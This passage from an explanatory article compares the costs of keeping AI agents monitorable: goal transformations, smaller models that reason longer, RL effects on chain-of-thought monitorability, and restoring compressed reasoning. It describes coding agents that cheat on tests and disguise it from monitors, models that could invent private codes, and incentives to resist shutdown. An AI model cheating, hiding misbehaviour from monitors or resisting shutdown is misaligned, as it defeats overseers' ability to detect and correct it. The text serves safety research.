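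These figures measure usefulness by the original goal, which may not be what the developer wants. When the monitor blocks a cheat worth 10, the agent's score on that goal falls by 10, but the developer loses only the time spent on a bad program.

### Monitors that cannot deter

People often install monitors to discourage bad behaviour as well as to detect it. A monitor can't discourage an agent with a monitorable goal, because the monitor's presence doesn't change what the agent does. Safety then depends entirely on detecting misbehaviour and intervening in time.

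Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the coding agent's open cheats and none of its disguised ones. As before, an open cheat is worth 10 if nobody stops it and a disguised cheat is worth 8. The table shows what happens over 1,000 tasks, before the developer uses any reports to correct the reward.

| Agent | Value of honest work | What the agent does | Honest programs | Cheats blocked | Cheats that get through |
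|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal | 9 | Works honestly | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary goal | 6 | Cheats in disguise | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Transformed goal | 9 or 6 | Cheats openly | 0 | 950 | 50 |

When honest work is worth 9, the monitor deters the ordinary agent from ever cheating. Transforming its goal would replace 1,000 honest programs with 950 blocked cheats and 50 successful ones. When honest work is worth 6, the monitor doesn't deter the ordinary agent at all, and transforming its goal reduces successful cheats from 1,000 to 50.

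Most agents would probably fall between these cases. Let $q$ be the share of tasks on which the monitor deters the ordinary agent, and assume that it cheats in disguise on the rest. Let $d$ be the share of open cheats that the monitor catches and $e$ the share of disguised ones. Even if the transformed agent cheats on every task, fewer of its cheats get through when

$$1-d < (1-q)(1-e)$$

With the monitor in the table, this holds as long as deterrence works on fewer than 95% of tasks. With a monitor that catches 60% of open cheats and 50% of disguised ones, that threshold falls to 20%. The transformation is therefore most useful when the agent is good at disguise but the monitor is good at spotting open misbehaviour. It is a bad choice for an agent that already behaves well because it expects to be caught, at least if overseers can keep watching it.

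The timing of the monitor's check also matters. A cheat caught before the program runs does no damage, but if the monitor reads a log an hour later, a cheat the agent didn't hide may already have deleted a database. In that case, deterring the cheat would have been more valuable than detecting it. Hudson acknowledges that corrigibility has a corresponding limit, since an agent can do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

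He also warns that overseers may have no good way to intervene. Society could come to depend on AI systems so heavily that shutting them down would do more harm than leaving them on. If the systems work on tasks that people do not understand, nobody may be able to say what a better goal would be. In either situation, overseers might be unable to act on accurate reports from a candid agent.

### Smaller models that reason for longer

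Developers can also accept some loss of performance or use more computing power to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". To study it, the company pretrained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems.

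OpenAI ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort. It measured capability by the average pass rate on three benchmarks, and monitorability with its suite of 13 evaluations, which have 24 test environments in total. It could then compare models of different sizes at the same capability.

A small model that reasoned for longer could perform as well as a large model at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor. One likely reason is that the small model does less computation for each token it writes, so it has to write down more of the steps that the large model can do internally.

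The longer reasoning takes more computing power. Suppose the large model has 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one has 20 billion and needs 8,000. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model uses about 1.6 times as much. The monitor also has eight times as much text to read.

OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" both for this extra computation and for a loss of capability. Capability is lost because the developer could have used the extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would make that model more capable. By using it on the small model instead, the developer gives up a little capability and gets much better monitorability.

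This option is most useful where a developer would otherwise run a large model at low effort. OpenAI did not show that a small model can replace the best available model at its highest effort. It trained each model only once, and its "medium" model did not fit the trend in monitorability. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, so the loss in capability could be different on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also did not count the time users spend waiting, which could rule out the small model for some products.

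Follow-up questions can require less computation, because the developer can ask them after the model has answered and only about runs that look suspicious. If the developer questions 2% of runs and this doubles the computation for each of them, total computation rises by only 2%. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the questions helped most when the original reasoning was short.

### Does reinforcement learning improve monitorability for free?

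In the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI tracked, monitorability rose in the first training steps. If training for correct answers reliably has this effect, developers get some monitorability without giving up usefulness.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The models were rewarded for correct answers, with a small additional reward for using the right format, but not for informative reasoning.

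The training data consisted of 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science problems and 5,000 instruction-following tasks, whose answers must satisfy explicit constraints. Xiong and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on different parts of this data for 800 steps. They measured monitorability mostly by planting misleading hints in test questions, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of leaked grading code. A larger model then read the tested model's reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. They scored the results with OpenAI's metric, which runs from 0 to 1.

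The table gives the average gains for the two models on science, coding and general questions.

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

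Most of the improvement in monitorability came early in training, and its size depended on the data. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on coding and in a test of deliberate underperformance. The early gains may be somewhat inflated, because Xiong and colleagues took the highest score from the first 300 steps. If scores fluctuate, the highest of several will tend to exceed the starting score even when monitorability hasn't changed.

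Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 steps on instruction following. Qwen3-4B's peak score was 0.639, compared with 0.633 when they mixed all four kinds from the start, and the DeepSeek model's was 0.566, compared with 0.500. But the two-stage training lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800, which could explain some of the difference.

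#### The link with capability

The correlation between capability and monitorability varied by model and subject. For the DeepSeek model, it was positive in mathematics but often negative in other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. These mixed results suggest that greater monitorability doesn't always mean less capability, and that it isn't simply a by-product of capability either.

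Some training choices did involve a tradeoff between performance and monitorability. Training the DeepSeek model on instruction following alone made it more monitorable, but it performed substantially worse. Xiong and colleagues also trained this model on mathematics with different limits on response length. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

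This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training. They suggest that a generous limit in training encourages rambling or repetitive reasoning.

After training on problems it rarely solved, the DeepSeek model performed significantly worse than after training on easy ones, and its average monitorability was lower (0.21 compared with 0.39). Developers may therefore improve both performance and monitorability by avoiding problems far beyond a model's ability.

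Some of the apparent improvement may come from the test itself. Checkpoints with higher scores tended to pay more attention to the prompt, which contained the planted hints, both while reasoning and while answering. So a model could score better by mentioning whatever it was given, even if its reasoning had little effect on its answer. To check this, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of a model's reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the hint scores for Qwen3-4B but were less consistent for the DeepSeek model.

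### Paying to restore lost reasoning

Shorter reasoning is cheaper, so developers have a reason to compress it, but compression reduces monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the saving a developer would have to give up to recover the lost monitorability.

They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason more briefly. A judge model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4, based on whether it was readable and contained everything needed to reach the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 after 200 training steps.

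They then trained the model to write reasoning that was more informative about its output. For each prompt they sampled $n$ pieces of reasoning, each with its own output, and gave pair $i$ the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in}}{n}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives output $i$ after reading the prompt and reasoning $k$. Suppose there are two samples and the output is one token long. If its probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other sample's, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.47. If the output is equally likely after either reasoning, its own reasoning contains no distinctive information about it and the reward is 0.

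This reward does not depend on any monitor, so training on it does not teach the model to evade a particular one. Anwar and colleagues concentrated training on the least informative reasoning. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs it produced after a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

The table shows the results for the model with 200 steps of compression, under the looser of two limits on how much the model could change.

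| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the first two tests, the model recovered a much larger share of its lost monitorability than it gave up in savings. On AIME, it recovered 23.6% of the lost monitorability but gave up 27.5% of the savings, a slightly larger share. The absolute changes are also small, since recovering 56.3% on GPQA-Diamond adds only about 0.18 to a score out of 4. Performance on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved.

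The same training can make a model use more compute if nobody has compressed its reasoning first. On GPQA-Diamond, the original model's reasoning grew about 62%, from an average of 70.8 sentences to 114.5. On a set of ethical questions, a smaller version's reasoning roughly doubled in length.

In another experiment, monitorability and usefulness improved together. Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model they had trained to cheat on visible tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. After the new training, the share of its programs that passed hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%. The monitor wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest programs, up from 2.9%. When they trained the model without the penalty for changing how outputs followed from reasoning, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest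 programs.

This differs from what Hudson's transformation would do, because the model cheated much less instead of cheating more openly. The experiment also began with a model that the researchers had deliberately made worse, so it does not show that a developer could expect similar gains with a model that already works well.

### The cost of keeping readable reasoning

A developer might lose much more performance by rejecting an architecture that makes reasoning unreadable. Such an architecture could let a model do long calculations internally before it writes anything, or let agents exchange internal activations instead of text. The loss would depend on how much better, if at all, it performs than one that keeps reasoning in writing.

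Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish how they plan to make this choice and to report opaque serial depth, which measures the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing readable text. The reports would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, and outside experts would check them. They would include research prototypes, partly because an architecture is easier to abandon early. The proposal doesn't estimate how much performance a company would lose by choosing a more monitorable architecture, and outsiders could not easily do so without the information it asks companies to publish.

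### Comparing the costs

The table collects the main costs of other approaches, including several from earlier sections.

| Approach | Cost | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model that reasons for longer, as OpenAI tested | More computation, and slightly less capability than a larger model could provide with it | Reasoning that is easier to monitor |
| A shorter response limit in training, as Xiong and colleagues tested | Slightly lower performance | A monitorability score of 0.36 instead of 0.29 |
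| Training to restore compressed reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues tested | 19.8% of the token savings on GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% of the lost monitorability |
| Training answers to be easy to check | 60% accuracy instead of 80% in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment | Solutions that people can judge faster and more accurately |
| A separate model that translates solutions | 56.9% accuracy instead of 57.0%, plus the cost of the second model | Solutions written for checking, though nobody has tested them on people |
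| MONA | Mostly reward from hacks in its original tests, but possibly good strategies elsewhere | No incentive for plans that undermine later oversight |
| MONA with learned approval | Intended behaviour in 11.9% of cases in Heath's best run | No tampering in that run |
| A path-specific objective | Up to 15% more training time in the recommendation experiment | No reward for influencing a protected variable |

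The loss of usefulness is less predictable under a 2025 proposal by Elliott Thornley. He suggests that agents choose as though they could not affect how long they will keep running, which removes the reason to resist shutdown. Hudson objects that very unlikely events can then dominate the agent's choices. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if it finishes and −30 if someone stops it early, which happens once in 1,000 runs. Plan B is worth 5 if it finishes and 0 if someone stops it, which happens 30% of the time. An agent that assumes a 30% chance of being stopped under either plan values A at −2 and B at 3.5, so it picks B, even though A is actually worth about 9.96 on average.

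The figures in the table cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different kinds of loss. Losing 20 percentage points of accuracy means more wrong answers, while losing 20% of token savings means a larger computing bill. The methods also have different benefits. An easily checked answer can still come from a process that nobody understands, and MONA prevents some bad plans without making the agent's reasoning clearer.

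The baselines also differ. When an ordinary agent earns part of its reward by cheating, a method that stops the cheating appears to reduce performance even if its honest work is just as good. The two monitorability scores also measure different things. Xiong and colleagues tested whether a monitor noticed the influence of planted hints, while Anwar and colleagues asked a judge whether the reasoning was readable and complete.

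To rank the methods fairly, researchers would have to apply each one to the same model and tasks with the same amount of compute. They would measure how much honest work the model completes and how much misbehaviour the monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. Hudson's transformation belongs in that comparison, since nobody has yet measured how much usefulness a language model loses when trained with it.
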